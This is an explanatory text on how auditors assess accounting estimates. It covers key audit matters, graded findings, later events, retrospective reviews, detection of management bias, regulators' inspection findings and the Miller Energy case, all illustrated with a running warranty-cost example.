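For a long time, auditors usually reported only that the accounts were acceptable or, rarely, that something was wrong with them. They can now also describe the estimates they found most difficult to audit.

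Under international standards, the auditor's report on a listed company includes key audit matters, the matters that were most significant in the audit. An estimate may be one if its uncertainty took up a lot of the auditor's attention. The American equivalent is a critical audit matter. It must relate to a material item, have demanded especially difficult or subjective judgement, and be something the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the company's audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts and the audit). The auditor explains why the matter was difficult and what work it involved.

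The UK adopted this kind of report early. In 2012 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), changed its standards to require auditors of large listed companies to describe the main risks they found, the scope of their work and the materiality they used. The FRC's *Extended auditor's reports* (2016) covers 278 reports from the second year of the new rules. Estimates featured heavily in them, with goodwill impairment appearing in 43% of the reports, tax also in 43%, and write-downs of other assets in 29%.

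Investors liked the new reports but wanted numbers. In its report on the London Stock Exchange Group, EY described testing how far "reasonable alternative assumptions" would change the value of the company's goodwill. Investors told the FRC that such statements were of limited use unless they knew what the assumptions were. PwC disclosed a little more in its report on the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. It found the provisions for disputed taxes acceptable but warned that the range of possible results was broad, without indicating how broad.

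Deloitte's report on Intermediate Capital Group, an investment firm, was a rare exception because it showed readers the threshold, the result and the correction. Deloitte tested the value of the firm's collateralised loan obligations, which are slices of pooled company loans, and allowed a difference of 5%. Some of the firm's values fell outside that limit, so management revalued the loans and reduced the total by £504,000.

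Research that the FRC summarises suggests that investors used the new reports. Reid, Carcello, Li and Neal found that share trading increased around their publication at companies that few analysts followed, but not at companies that many followed. They also found fewer signs that companies were managing their profits, such as results that just met analysts' forecasts. But the UK introduced fuller reports by audit committees at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

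An auditor can describe a very wide range in a key audit matter and still give a clean opinion, provided that the evidence supports the range, management's figure is inside it and the notes are fair. But suppose a fire had destroyed the manufacturer's repair records and nobody had ever tested the new motor. The range would then be wide because evidence was missing, rather than because the future is uncertain. Under AS 2810, an auditor who can't get enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole should give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the matter in question, or a disclaimer, which declines to give an opinion. If the evidence is adequate but management refuses to correct a material misstatement, the auditor gives a qualified opinion or, if the error affects the accounts widely, an adverse one.

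In this example, the distinction between evidence that is missing and evidence that could not exist is clear enough. In a real audit, the distinction is often a matter of judgement, and a company has an incentive to argue that its estimate is simply uncertain.

### Grading management's judgement

A clean opinion doesn't show where in the range management's figure lies, and neither does a list of difficult estimates. An investor would probably like to know whether the manufacturer recorded $2.2 million or $3.0 million when the range is $2.16 million to $3.12 million. KPMG began providing this kind of information in the UK in early 2014.

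KPMG's audit report on the 2013 accounts of Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, included findings as well as risks and procedures. KPMG found the company's judgement "balanced" where accounting rules left room for interpretation. It described the estimates behind the profits of the civil aerospace business as "mildly cautious", so the company had probably recorded a little less profit than it could have. KPMG's report on New World Resources, a coal producer, found the estimated cost of closing and restoring its sites "acceptable but mildly optimistic", which made the liability somewhat lower than it could have been.

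Cates (2014), KPMG's head of audit in the UK, argued in *Audit reports* that telling readers an estimate was acceptable would add almost nothing, because a clean opinion already implies it. He argued that a useful finding had to show where in a range the estimate lay, and reported that this was easier for estimates than for choices between accounting treatments. He also raised the objection that boards might start to choose whatever figure their auditor regarded as the middle, to avoid an unflattering description, and the auditor would in effect be making the estimate.

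Auditors' grades for estimates, such as "mildly optimistic", are not a precise scale. Cates advised against seeking strict consistency in grading because he valued judgement over a mechanical formula, so the same grade may mean different things for a bank and a mine. Comparing one company's grades over time is safer. KPMG again found Rolls-Royce's civil aerospace estimates mildly cautious in the 2014 accounts and printed the previous year's finding beside the new one, so readers could see that the company had not changed its stance.

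Later in 2014 KPMG offered the same treatment to any client that wanted it. Collins and Cates (2014) explained in *Sharing audit insights* that the firm could not impose it, since audit findings are confidential and the company has to agree to their publication. Companies had to decide before the final stage of the audit began, so none could wait to see its grades first. But a company that expected bad grades could still decline, so the companies that volunteered were probably not typical.

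Few auditors volunteered findings on individual risks. In the FRC's first survey, three of 153 reports gave them, all from one KPMG partner. In the second, 56 of 278 did, but only five of those came from KPMG. PwC wrote 44, because it had decided to report results for all its clients. It worked the results into its description of the audit work so that readers would not take them for separate opinions on parts of the accounts. The FRC observed that this could make them hard to find. When it asked the audit firms why KPMG's approach hadn't spread, they answered that companies had shown little interest in it and in some cases were reluctant. Some companies feared that they could never drop the approach once they had adopted it.

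The international standard-setter's guidance on key audit matters allows but doesn't require auditors to indicate the outcome of their work, as long as they don't appear to give a separate opinion on each matter. EU rules required key observations "where relevant".

Two later reviews for the British government differed on whether to require graduated findings. According to the UK Government's *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2021), Sir John Kingman, in his review of the FRC, recommended that the regulator consider requiring them. Sir Donald Brydon, in his December 2019 review of auditing, preferred to leave their development to the market. In its response, the government asked the FRC to consider Brydon's recommendation and imposed no requirement.

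Brydon did propose another way to show readers the range. When management and the auditor disagreed by enough to change a valuation materially, the company's audit committee would report both starting positions and where the final figure lay between them, even if the two sides had since agreed. If the manufacturer's management had started at $2.0 million, the auditor had argued for $2.64 million, and they had settled on $2.2 million, shareholders would learn that the final figure was less than a third of the way from management's position to the auditor's. The government responded that the FRC would review its guidance for audit committees after the consultation.

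## How do auditors use later events and look for management bias?

Auditors usually finish their work weeks or months after the year ends, and by then some of the uncertainty in the accounts has been resolved. Customers have brought back faulty products, and debtors have paid or failed to pay. Auditors can compare management's estimates with this evidence, which is the third approach that both standards allow. They can also compare estimates from earlier years with what happened, which helps them see whether management's estimates tend to err in the same direction.

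### Evidence from after the year's end

A later event counts as evidence about an estimate only to the extent that it reflects conditions on the measurement date, which is the day the estimate refers to. For most estimates in annual accounts, that is the last day of the financial year.

Suppose the manufacturer's year ends on 31 December and its auditor signs the report at the end of February. In those two months, customers bring in 900 of the 100,000 products for repair. With earlier models, a fifth of the repairs on a year's sales came in the first two months of the next year. The 900 returns therefore point to about 4,500 repairs, a failure rate of 4.5%, which would cost $2.25 million at $500 each. The auditor can use this evidence to assess the year-end estimate because the weak motors were already in the products on 31 December.

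Now suppose the government imposes a tariff on imported motors in February, and the average repair rises from $500 to $540. At management's failure rate, this will cost the company another $160,000. But there was no tariff on 31 December, and if nobody had reason to expect one, the new price is not evidence that $500 was wrong. The company may have to describe a large change like this in the notes, but the company does not revise its estimate.

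A customer's bankruptcy in January may or may not be evidence that its debt was already doubtful at the end of December. If the customer had missed payments for the previous six months, the auditor has good evidence that it was. If the customer was healthy until a fire destroyed its uninsured warehouse in January, the debt was sound at the year's end.

Under AS 2501, auditors take into account changes in the company's circumstances and other conditions since the measurement date. The PCAOB notes that such changes become more likely as time passes. A sale in the first week of January is therefore normally better evidence of a December value than one in late February.

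Sometimes a later event provides all the evidence the auditor needs. The HKICPA text gives the examples of a company paying staff bonuses soon after the year's end and selling its entire stock of a discontinued product. The warranty estimate is harder to check. If the warranty runs for two years, two months of returns cover only a small part of it. The 4.5% projection also depends on a fifth of repairs coming early, so it is too high if the new motor fails sooner than the old one but no more often. An auditor would therefore use the returns together with the engineers' tests. Later prices are often irrelevant to fair value estimates.

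International standards require even auditors who choose another approach to look for events up to the date of their report that the accounts should reflect or disclose. An auditor who finished testing the 4% in mid-January would have to reconsider it when the returns came in.

### Comparing past estimates with what happened

In a retrospective review, the auditor compares estimates in earlier accounts with their outcomes. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud, requires this review for last year's estimates that carry a fraud risk. ISA 540 (Revised) requires it for estimates more generally, as part of assessing where this year's accounts might be wrong. If an estimate has no outcome yet, the auditor can compare it with management's later re-estimate. The review can cover several years if outcomes take that long to emerge.

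Suppose the auditor of the manufacturer's 2025 accounts looks at four earlier years of sales whose two-year warranties have run out. In millions of dollars, the record is:

| Year of sale | Estimate | Actual cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 0.12 |
| 2021 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| 2022 | 1.70 | 1.84 | 0.14 |
| 2023 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.18 |

Each shortfall is well below materiality, so no single year would have caused much concern, but all four are in the same direction. If management were neutral, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, four shortfalls in a row would happen one time in 16, so the pattern suggests bias but is far from conclusive.

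The size of the errors is more informative, because the actual cost exceeded the estimate by 8% to 11% every year. Management may be consistently optimistic about the failure rate. It may also have left out repeat repairs, which add about 10% if one repair in ten has to be redone. The retrospective review can reveal such an omission, but testing the inputs to management's formula would not.

To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor compares each past assumption with what actually happened. If the failure rate and the cost per repair were both about right and the total still fell short, the formula is incomplete. A correct total doesn't show that the assumptions were right, because a failure rate that was too low may have offset a repair cost that was too high.

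For fair values, the HKICPA text suggests that auditors look at the assumptions behind the original estimate, not at the eventual sale price. If management valued a business by forecasting its cash flows, the auditor can compare the forecast with the cash that came in.

Auditors do not use the review to reopen judgements that were sound given the information available at the time. Suppose the 2023 repairs had cost $2.8 million instead of $1.98 million because a glue in the motor failed during an unusually hot summer. If nobody could have known about the problem when the company closed its 2023 accounts, the $1.8 million estimate stands. But if the engineers had reported it that November, the 2023 accounts may contain a misstatement. The auditor would also have reason to doubt that information from the engineers reliably reaches the people who make the estimates, and may need stronger evidence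 this year.

Without this rule, auditors would treat every bad outcome as a bad estimate, and management would learn to set aside too much. The rule also protects auditors, since the firm doing the review often approved last year's figure. The PCAOB's version refers specifically to the auditor's own judgements in the prior year. An auditor therefore has some incentive to conclude that a surprise was unforeseeable.

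A good record can also mislead an auditor. If management's warranty estimates have been accurate for years, the auditor may look less critically at this year's 4%, even though the motor is new.

### Signs of bias

Auditors can rarely observe management bias directly, so they look for indicators of it. Examples in the HKICPA text include:

- Management changes an estimate, or the method behind it, because it has made a subjective assessment that circumstances have changed.
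- Management chooses assumptions or data that produce a figure favourable to its own objectives.
- Management's figures show a pattern of optimism or pessimism.
- Management works out a reasonable range for several assumptions and takes the most favourable end of each.

For the warranty estimate, the last of these would mean combining a 4.5% failure rate with $480 per repair, which gives the lowest cost the auditor could accept.

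Management's response to the auditor can also be a sign of bias. Under AS 2810, the PCAOB treats correcting errors that understate profit while leaving those that overstate it as a form of bias. Another form is finding new errors that offset the ones the auditor found. Suppose the auditor reports that the warranty liability is $160,000 too low, and a day later management discovers that it has overstated its electricity bill by $155,000. The second error may be real, but the auditor has to find out why nobody noticed it before.

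### When every estimate leans the same way

Bias is often invisible in a single estimate. Suppose the manufacturer's accounts contain five estimates of cost, and the auditor has built a range for each. In millions of dollars:

| Estimate | Auditor's range | Best supported | Management's figure | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs | 2.16–3.12 | 2.64 | 2.20 | +0.44 |
| Unpaid customer bills | 0.80–1.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
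| Write-down of unsold stock | 0.50–0.95 | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Wear on machinery | 1.40–1.70 | 1.55 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Legal claims | 0.20–0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| **Total** | | **6.34** | **5.35** | **+0.99** |

Every figure is inside its range, so the nearest-end rule produces no misstatement. Together, however, the figures raise profit by $990,000 compared with the best-supported amounts. That is nearly twice the $500,000 materiality threshold and about a tenth of the company's $10 million profit before tax. Both standards therefore require auditors to consider estimates together as well as individually.

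Auditors also compare estimates across years. Suppose last year's estimates were grouped at the cautious end of their ranges and reduced profit by $600,000, while this year's were grouped at the optimistic end and raised it by $990,000. The company reported profit of $8.4 million last year and $10 million this year, a rise of 19%. With the best-supported estimates, profit would have been $9.0 million last year and $9.01 million this year, which is almost no growth. When estimates move from one end of their ranges to the other, the auditor has to evaluate under AS 2810 whether management is using the swing to reach a desired result.

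All five of this year's figures are in the most favourable third of their ranges. The chance of this would be (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, if each figure were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and all five were independent, but real estimates meet neither condition.

First, management should not choose at random, because the accounting rules may call for a particular kind of figure, such as a probability-weighted average or, for fair value, the most representative point in the range. These amounts are often near the middle, so neutral figures should fall in the most favourable third less than a third of the time. If the chance were one in five for each estimate, the chance for all five would be 1 in 3,125. But the right amount is not always near the middle, and neutral figures would look favourable if the auditor had set the ranges too high.

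Second, estimates in the same accounts are seldom independent, because the same people make them, often from the same forecast, and their assumptions have to be consistent. Expecting strong sales affects the estimates of how far to write down stock, how much customers will pay of what they owe, and how long machinery will last. If those three always fell in the same third, the chance for all five would rise to 1 in 27. If all five always moved together, it would be 1 in 3.

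Even if both assumptions held, 1 in 243 would be the probability of seeing this pattern if management were neutral, not the probability that management is neutral. An audit firm with 2,430 neutral clients, each with five such estimates, would expect about ten of them to show the pattern by chance. The pattern is a reason to ask management why the figures lean one way. If a single sales forecast explains most of it, the auditor can test that forecast. If the five estimates have nothing in common except the people who chose them, bias becomes a more likely explanation.

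### What the auditor does next, and when bias becomes fraud

An indicator of bias is not itself a misstatement when the auditor judges an individual estimate, so each of the five figures could stand. But ISA 540 (Revised) requires the auditor to evaluate what the indicator implies for the rest of the audit and record the conclusion. The auditor may then question management further, gather more evidence for the assumptions, or reassess risks that seemed low at the planning stage.

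AS 2810 also requires an auditor who identifies bias to evaluate whether its effect, together with any uncorrected misstatements, makes the accounts materially misstated. Management could therefore make five estimates that are each acceptable and still produce unacceptable accounts. The PCAOB gives no formula for measuring the effect, so an auditor who concluded that the manufacturer was biased would still have to decide how much of the $990,000 to attribute to bias.

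Bias becomes fraud when management intends to mislead. The HKICPA's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the Hong Kong edition of ISA 240 (Revised), defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. If an executive has seen tests showing 5% and hides them from the auditor to protect a bonus, the auditor has reason to suspect fraud, but does not decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense.

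Auditors respond differently to a misstatement that may be intentional, even when the amount is small. If its effect could be material or is hard to determine, the PCAOB requires the auditor to gather more evidence on whether fraud is likely. If senior executives are involved, the auditor also has to reconsider their integrity, and much of the other evidence may depend on it. The auditor reports fraud by senior management directly to the audit committee before issuing the audit report.

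Auditors have to look for bias even when they don't suspect any. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page lists reviewing estimates for bias as one of three required procedures for addressing the risk that management will override the company's controls. The other two are examining journal entries (the individual bookkeeping records behind the accounts) and looking into the business purpose of significant unusual transactions.

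ISA 240 (Revised) takes effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to most companies' 2027 accounts. It requires an auditor who finds indicators of bias to evaluate whether they may represent a fraud risk, consider the results of the retrospective review, and re-evaluate the estimates as a whole. If the auditor's report describes a key audit matter related to fraud, the subheading must make that clear. *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors' Role in Detecting Fraud* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets standards for audits of unlisted companies in the United States, approved its own new fraud standard on 20 August 2026.

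### Which way managers lean, and when auditors object

For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the then five largest firms to describe cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, meaning to steer reported profit towards a desired figure. The auditors described 515 attempts, more of which aimed to raise the current year's profit than to lower it. Auditors were more likely to require an adjustment when the attempt would raise that year's profit, when they considered the amount material, or when the client was small.

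The precision of the accounting rules also mattered. Managers tended to design transactions around precise rules, for example by drafting a lease to fall just short of a numerical threshold, and to rely on judgement where rules were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to require an adjustment in both situations. Many accounting estimates fall under imprecise rules, so auditors may find bias hardest to correct where managers have the most room for it. Attempts to lower profit were also more common under imprecise rules.

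Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, gives the breakdown of the 515 attempts:

| What happened to the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Auditor required an adjustment | 44% |
| Auditor thought the client had shown that it followed the rules | 21% |
| Auditor lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong | 17% |
| Other reasons, usually because the amount was immaterial | 18% |

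The 44% is not a detection rate, because auditors could describe only the attempts they had noticed and still remembered. The sample also came from a single firm. The 17% is the most relevant figure for estimates. In these cases, the auditor believed the client was managing its earnings but could not show that the client's position was wrong, which is the likely result when a biased figure falls inside a wide range.

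Bias towards lower profit gets less attention but can be just as misleading. Yim quotes a 1998 speech by Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, who said companies used unrealistic assumptions about returns, loan losses and warranty costs to "stash accruals in cookie jars during the good times" for use in the bad ones. Yim's example is Medicis, a drug company whose allowance for returned products was wrong in several years. The PCAOB fined its auditor, Ernst & Young, $2 million for not properly evaluating the allowance in the 2005 to 2007 audits. Medicis said its corrected accounts showed higher profit over the six years combined and denied any improper effort to inflate earnings. The case shows that auditors can be punished for errors that did not raise a company's reported profit overall, but it does not establish that management deliberately saved up profit.

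Yim also points out that companies risk little by proposing a borderline figure. If the auditor objects, the company usually corrects the figure before publishing its results, but the auditor may face weeks or months of negotiation and could lose the client.

Some companies announce their profit before the audit is complete, which can also weaken the auditor's position. The CFA Institute (2019) summarises an experiment in which auditors assessed a hypothetical company's tax estimate. The auditors were significantly less likely to push for an adjustment to aggressive reporting when the company had already announced its earnings. A real auditor in that position might receive good evidence in February, such as the 900 returned products, and be reluctant to act on it.

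Pressure to meet expectations may also lead managers to move from permitted choices to forbidden ones. *Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope* examined companies that faced SEC enforcement action. In the 12 quarters before the manipulation began, these companies beat analysts' forecasts about 86% of the time, compared with 75% for comparison companies. The difference is roughly one quarter in 12, so repeatedly beating forecasts is a weak warning sign on its own.

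The new AS 2501 was meant to make auditors more alert to bias, but auditors who concentrate on bias may miss other problems. An estimate can also be unreliable because the evidence is poor, even if management is neutral. In the experiment reported in *Does Emphasizing Management Bias Decrease Auditors' Sensitivity to Measurement Imprecision?*, participants acting as auditors received either a one-sided emphasis on bias or a more balanced one. When managers had relatively weak incentives to mislead, participants who received the one-sided emphasis relaxed their scrutiny more than the others did. The setting was simplified, but the warranty example illustrates the risk. An auditor who is satisfied that management has no reason to distort the 4% figure may forget to ask how many motors the engineers tested.

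## How well do these techniques work in practice?

Audit regulators inspect a selection of finished audits every year, and they find problems with estimates at a higher rate than with any other part of the work. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) pooled the results of 836 inspections of listed companies' audits, all by firms in the six largest audit networks. Inspectors found at least one significant failure to meet auditing standards in 292 of these audits, or 35%. That rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 but has risen every year since. The networks have agreed with the regulators to aim for 24% by 2027.

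### What inspectors find

Inspectors don't look at every part of an audit. In the 2025 survey they examined the work on accounting estimates in 498 of the 836 audits and had findings about it in 112. The figures for the last five surveys are:

| Survey | Audits where inspectors examined estimates | Audits with a finding on estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 573 | 107 | 19% |
| 2022 | 562 | 97 | 17% |
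| 2023 | 538 | 98 | 18% |
| 2024 | 472 | 77 | 16% |
| 2025 | 498 | 112 | 22% |

In all five surveys, inspectors found problems with estimates at a higher rate than in any other area. In 2025 the next highest rate was for the testing of internal controls, at 14%. The 112 audits with problems in their estimates are 13% of all 836, but inspectors did not check estimates in 338 of the 836, so nobody knows how many of those had the same problems.

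The rise from 16% to 22% is hard to interpret because the audits were not random samples. If they had been, and the work had been equally good in both years, a difference this large would have arisen by chance about one time in 65. IFIAR also warns against reading much into a single year's change, partly because the regulators and audits in the survey vary from year to year.

A finding on an estimate usually means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support the opinion. An auditor who had only asked the product manager about the 4% failure rate would therefore get a finding regardless of how many products later failed. A finding can also mean that the auditor missed, or failed to address, a material or probable material error in the company's accounting. IFIAR does not count how many findings involved an actual misstatement.

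The 22% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary audits. Inspectors tend to pick audits that look risky, and Ho (2026), in *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*, notes that their samples are not representative. But the survey covers only firms in the six networks, and in the United States smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, but in only 20% of those by the four largest American firms. Both rates had fallen since 2023, from 46% and 26%, while the rate in the international survey was rising.

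IFIAR also asked regulators what had gone wrong. Their answers for estimates in 2025 were:

| What the auditor failed to do | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether assumptions were reasonable, including any contrary evidence | 95 | 57% |
| Test the accuracy of the data sufficiently | 31 | 19% |
| Assess the risks sufficiently | 25 | 15% |
| Consider signs of bias adequately | 10 | 6% |
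| Take relevant variables into account | 4 | 2% |
| Evaluate how management considered alternative assumptions | 1 | 1% |

Most failures therefore concern whether 4% is reasonable, the question that matters most for the warranty estimate. Findings of this kind rose from 62 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in findings on estimates. The number for bias may be low because auditors usually consider bias properly, or because inspectors find it as hard to recognise from an audit file as auditors do from the accounts.

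Audits of banks and insurers that regulators consider important to the whole financial system have a worse overall record. Inspectors had findings in 18 of 39 such audits in 2025, or 46%. But when they examined loan losses, they had findings on them in only three of 26 audits. Over the five surveys, they had findings on loan losses in 22 of 124 audits, or 18%, about the same rate as for estimates in general. The yearly numbers are too small to show a trend.

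Investors can rarely use regulators' published results to judge a particular company. Of the 41 regulators that publish results on individual audits, 33 don't name the audit firm, and only one names both the firm and the company.

### What regulators and auditors told the IAASB

In its 2026 review of ISA 540 (Revised), the IAASB asked people who work with the standard what had improved since it took effect. The replies listed on the page for the *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised) Survey* (2026) came from regulators such as the UK's FRC, audit firms including KPMG and PwC, and several Saudi banks and finance companies.

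Most published views of the standard itself are favourable. In its *Post Implementation Review of International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 540 (Revised)* (2026), IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, credited the standard with stronger requirements, better-focused risk assessment and more sceptical auditors. IOSCO also noted that inspectors reported findings on estimates less often in the five years to 2025 than in the five years to 2020.

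That comparison is weaker than it looks, because inspection results arrive late. About 91% of the audits in the 2025 survey covered 2023 or 2024 accounts. If the 2021 survey had a similar delay, it mostly covered 2019 and 2020 accounts, and many of those audits followed the old standard. The survey also includes American audits, which follow the PCAOB's rules. The 2025 rate, which comes from audits well after the change, is the highest of the five.

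The most detailed of these replies came from South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), which also sets the country's auditing standards. Before answering the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026), it consulted people from four audit networks, the professional body for accountants and the banking supervisor, among others. IRBA agreed that auditors now pay more attention to how management makes its estimates. It also reported that auditors have significant difficulty challenging management's judgements, responding to signs of bias and weighing contradictory evidence. Its inspectors often found auditors relying on what management told them, or on the company's own data, without enough evidence from other sources.

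IRBA mostly blamed the way auditors apply the standard. Some don't know the client's industry well enough, and others receive the estimate with little time left to question it. IRBA did not report serious difficulty with testing management's process, but its inspections often found that auditors had not properly evaluated the data, method and assumptions. Auditors may think they know how to test management's process and still not do enough testing.

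Auditors are unsure how wide a range can be and still provide useful evidence. IRBA also found that auditors struggle when they test part of management's estimate and develop their own figure for the rest. For the warranty estimate, an auditor might accept $500 per repair and develop a range of 4.5% to 6% for the failure rate. The low end is then $2.25 million, and the misstatement is $250,000. If the auditor also treats $480 per repair as reasonable, the low end drops to $2.16 million and the misstatement to $160,000. The auditor has to decide whether the tests of management's $500 showed it to be the only reasonable cost or one of several.

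IRBA rated retrospective reviews as a significant difficulty and agreed that the time they take outweighs their benefit for assessing risk. Auditors can compare past forecasts of income with actual income, but they can't check a discount rate this way because no later event reveals what the right rate was. Auditors also plan their work months before management prepares the new estimate, and they often leave the review until the testing stage, when it is too late to guide the plan. The effort seems better spent on simple, repeated estimates such as warranty costs.

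Auditors are unsure how thoroughly to check an expert's work when they could not have done it themselves. Some file the expert's report without assessing it, a fault PCAOB staff had also found. When management's expert and the auditor's expert use different assumptions, an auditor who is neither an actuary nor an engineer has to evaluate the disagreement.

Some IOSCO members still see generic disclosures about estimates, even though the accounting rules call for specific assumptions and a sensitivity analysis. IOSCO asked for more guidance on how auditors should test these disclosures, and on ranges, retrospective reviews, contradictory evidence and the use of later events.

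EFAA, which represents European accountants who serve small and medium-sized businesses, reported that documentation and the amount of work on simple estimates were a burden. IRBA also saw auditors do too much or too little work on moderately complex estimates. Managers of small companies may lack the skills to make an estimate. If the auditor then works out a figure and management simply adopts it, the auditor's independence is at risk.

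More complex models may add to these difficulties. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2026) warned that "black box" models can make it harder for auditors to apply judgement and scepticism. IRBA worried that the standard may suit traditional estimates better than estimates that depend on such models.

The review has not yet changed the rules. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), updated in October, reports that the board considered the replies in September and discussed issuing non-binding guidance and making small amendments to the standard. The agenda for its 7–10 December meeting (IAASB, 2026) includes proposed recommendations and a draft statement on the feedback. IRBA favoured guidance for most problems but wanted limited amendments for some, including retrospective reviews.

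### Why auditors tend to follow management's model

Inspection reports describe what auditors failed to do but give little sense of why. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) draws on interviews with 24 experienced auditors and on problems reported by PCAOB inspectors. The auditors tended to check management's model piece by piece instead of asking whether the estimate as a whole made sense, so they could miss conflicts between the estimate and what they had learned elsewhere in the audit.

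Griffith and colleagues traced this habit partly to auditing standards and firms' procedures, which encouraged auditors to see their job as verifying management's number. Auditors' limited knowledge of valuation made it worse, since checking whether an input matches a document is easier than judging whether a model suits the asset. The 24 interviews can't show how common the habit is, and they predate the current standards. But the PCAOB had the same concern when it reworded its standard, and the 95 findings on assumptions in 2025 suggest that the habit persists.

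In an experiment published the same year, *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, the three researchers and Young tested whether changing how auditors think would help. Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh whether to do something, from an implemental one, in which they have decided to do it and are working out how. An auditor with a list of procedures to complete is likely to be in the implemental mindset. The researchers prompted some auditors to deliberate and gave them a case with an unreasonable estimate. These auditors were better at recognising that the estimate was unreasonable because they made more use of contradictory information from other parts of the audit.

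In the warranty example, that information might be the service department's budget for 5,000 repairs. An auditor testing the warranty formula has no reason to open the service budget, and a colleague who has read the budget may not be thinking about warranties. The experiment suggests that auditors can connect the two if they treat the estimate as an open question. It used a short, hypothetical case with no client to argue back, so the effect could be smaller in a real audit.

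In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel and colleagues (2016) asked experienced auditors to evaluate a subordinate who had investigated a suspicious item. The evaluators rated the subordinate less favourably when the investigation found no misstatement, even though the decision to investigate was equally sensible. Most questions about a 4% failure rate will lead to an acceptable explanation, so an ambitious junior auditor may learn to ask fewer of them.

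For *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, Cannon and Bedard (2017) asked auditors to describe their own work on fair values that had been difficult to audit. The uncertainty in these estimates was often larger than materiality, which agrees with what Christensen and colleagues had found in companies' accounts. Because the auditors described cases they considered challenging, the study does not show how often this happens among fair values generally, but it does show that wide ranges are a practical problem for working auditors.

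Better habits would help auditors notice overlooked evidence much more than they would help them predict the future. An auditor who thinks more openly may notice the cheaper motor that management ignored, but still can't know in February how many motors will fail over the next two years.

### Miller Energy: assets bought for a few million dollars and recorded at $480 million

Auditors sometimes accept estimates that are too far from the available evidence for uncertainty to explain their decision. In 2017 the SEC penalised KPMG over its audit of Miller Energy Resources, which in late 2009 had bought oil and gas properties in Alaska that had belonged to a bankrupt company. According to the SEC's order, Miller paid $2.25 million in cash and took on certain liabilities, then recorded the assets at about $480 million, more than 200 times the cash price.

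American accounting rules allow a company to record a gain on a purchase like this. The buyer of a business generally records the assets it acquires at fair value, and if they are worth more than the price, the difference is a profit called a bargain purchase gain. Real bargains exist, especially when a bankrupt owner has to sell, but an apparent bargain may also be a valuation error, so the rules require the buyer to recheck its measurements before recording the gain.

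About $368 million of the $480 million was for the oil and gas. That figure came from a reserve report, in which petroleum engineers estimate how much can be extracted and what it will earn. The other $110 million or so was for equipment and facilities.

Testing the method would have exposed the $110 million as double counting. The company needed its wells, pipelines and platforms to earn the cash forecast in the reserve report, so the $368 million already included their value. It is like valuing a taxi business on its future fares and then adding the price of the taxis.

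Even without the equipment, the valuation would be $368 million, more than 160 times the cash price. The auditor also had to ask whether a reserve report could support a fair value. A reserve report applies a standard discount to an engineering forecast, while fair value depends on what a buyer would pay after allowing for the risk that the wells produce less than expected or cost more to run. Tracing the $368 million to the report would therefore confirm only that Miller had copied the number correctly, not what the properties were worth.

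An independent estimate would probably have revealed the error most quickly, because the same assets had recently sold for a few million dollars. An auditor who started from that price would have needed strong evidence to reach even $50 million, while one who started from $480 million could spend weeks checking the oil price and production forecasts without asking why nobody else had offered more.

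KPMG became Miller's auditor in early 2011 and audited the accounts for the year to April 2011. Miller had by then owned the properties for more than a year, so KPMG could also test the valuation by comparing actual production and running costs with the forecasts behind it. A large gap would have been a reason to examine the original assumptions closely.

A smaller firm had accepted the valuation the year before, but KPMG still needed its own evidence because the figure remained in the accounts it was auditing. The SEC found that KPMG and its partner on the audit, John Riordan, had not properly assessed the risks of taking on Miller as a client or staffed the audit properly. It also found that they had failed to deal with known facts that cast serious doubt on the valuation, and had missed the double counting.

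KPMG paid more than $6.2 million. Most of that was its returned fees with interest, and $1 million was a penalty. Riordan paid $25,000 and lost the right to audit public companies, but could reapply after two years. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The auditors had several techniques that would have worked. The simplest required only the purchase price and a willingness to treat it as evidence against management. One case can't show how often audits fail this badly, especially since regulators pursue the worst ones. But it resembles the most common finding in the inspection data, which is that auditors failed to question assumptions when other evidence contradicted them.

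### What inspections do not count

Auditors' best defence is that much of their useful work doesn't appear in these statistics. If management raises its warranty estimate from $2.0 million to $2.16 million because the auditor objects, the published accounts contain only the second figure. Inspectors may read about the change in the audit file, but IFIAR's survey doesn't count misstatements that auditors prevented. Investors likewise saw only the final figures after the adjustments that auditors described to Nelson and colleagues.

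Researchers can rarely compare accounts before and after an audit, because companies don't publish the earlier version. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) obtained both versions for companies in China and concluded in *The Effect of Audit Adjustments on Earnings Quality* that auditors' adjustments improved the quality of reported profits. Their data covered profit as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from estimates, and the results may not apply in other countries.

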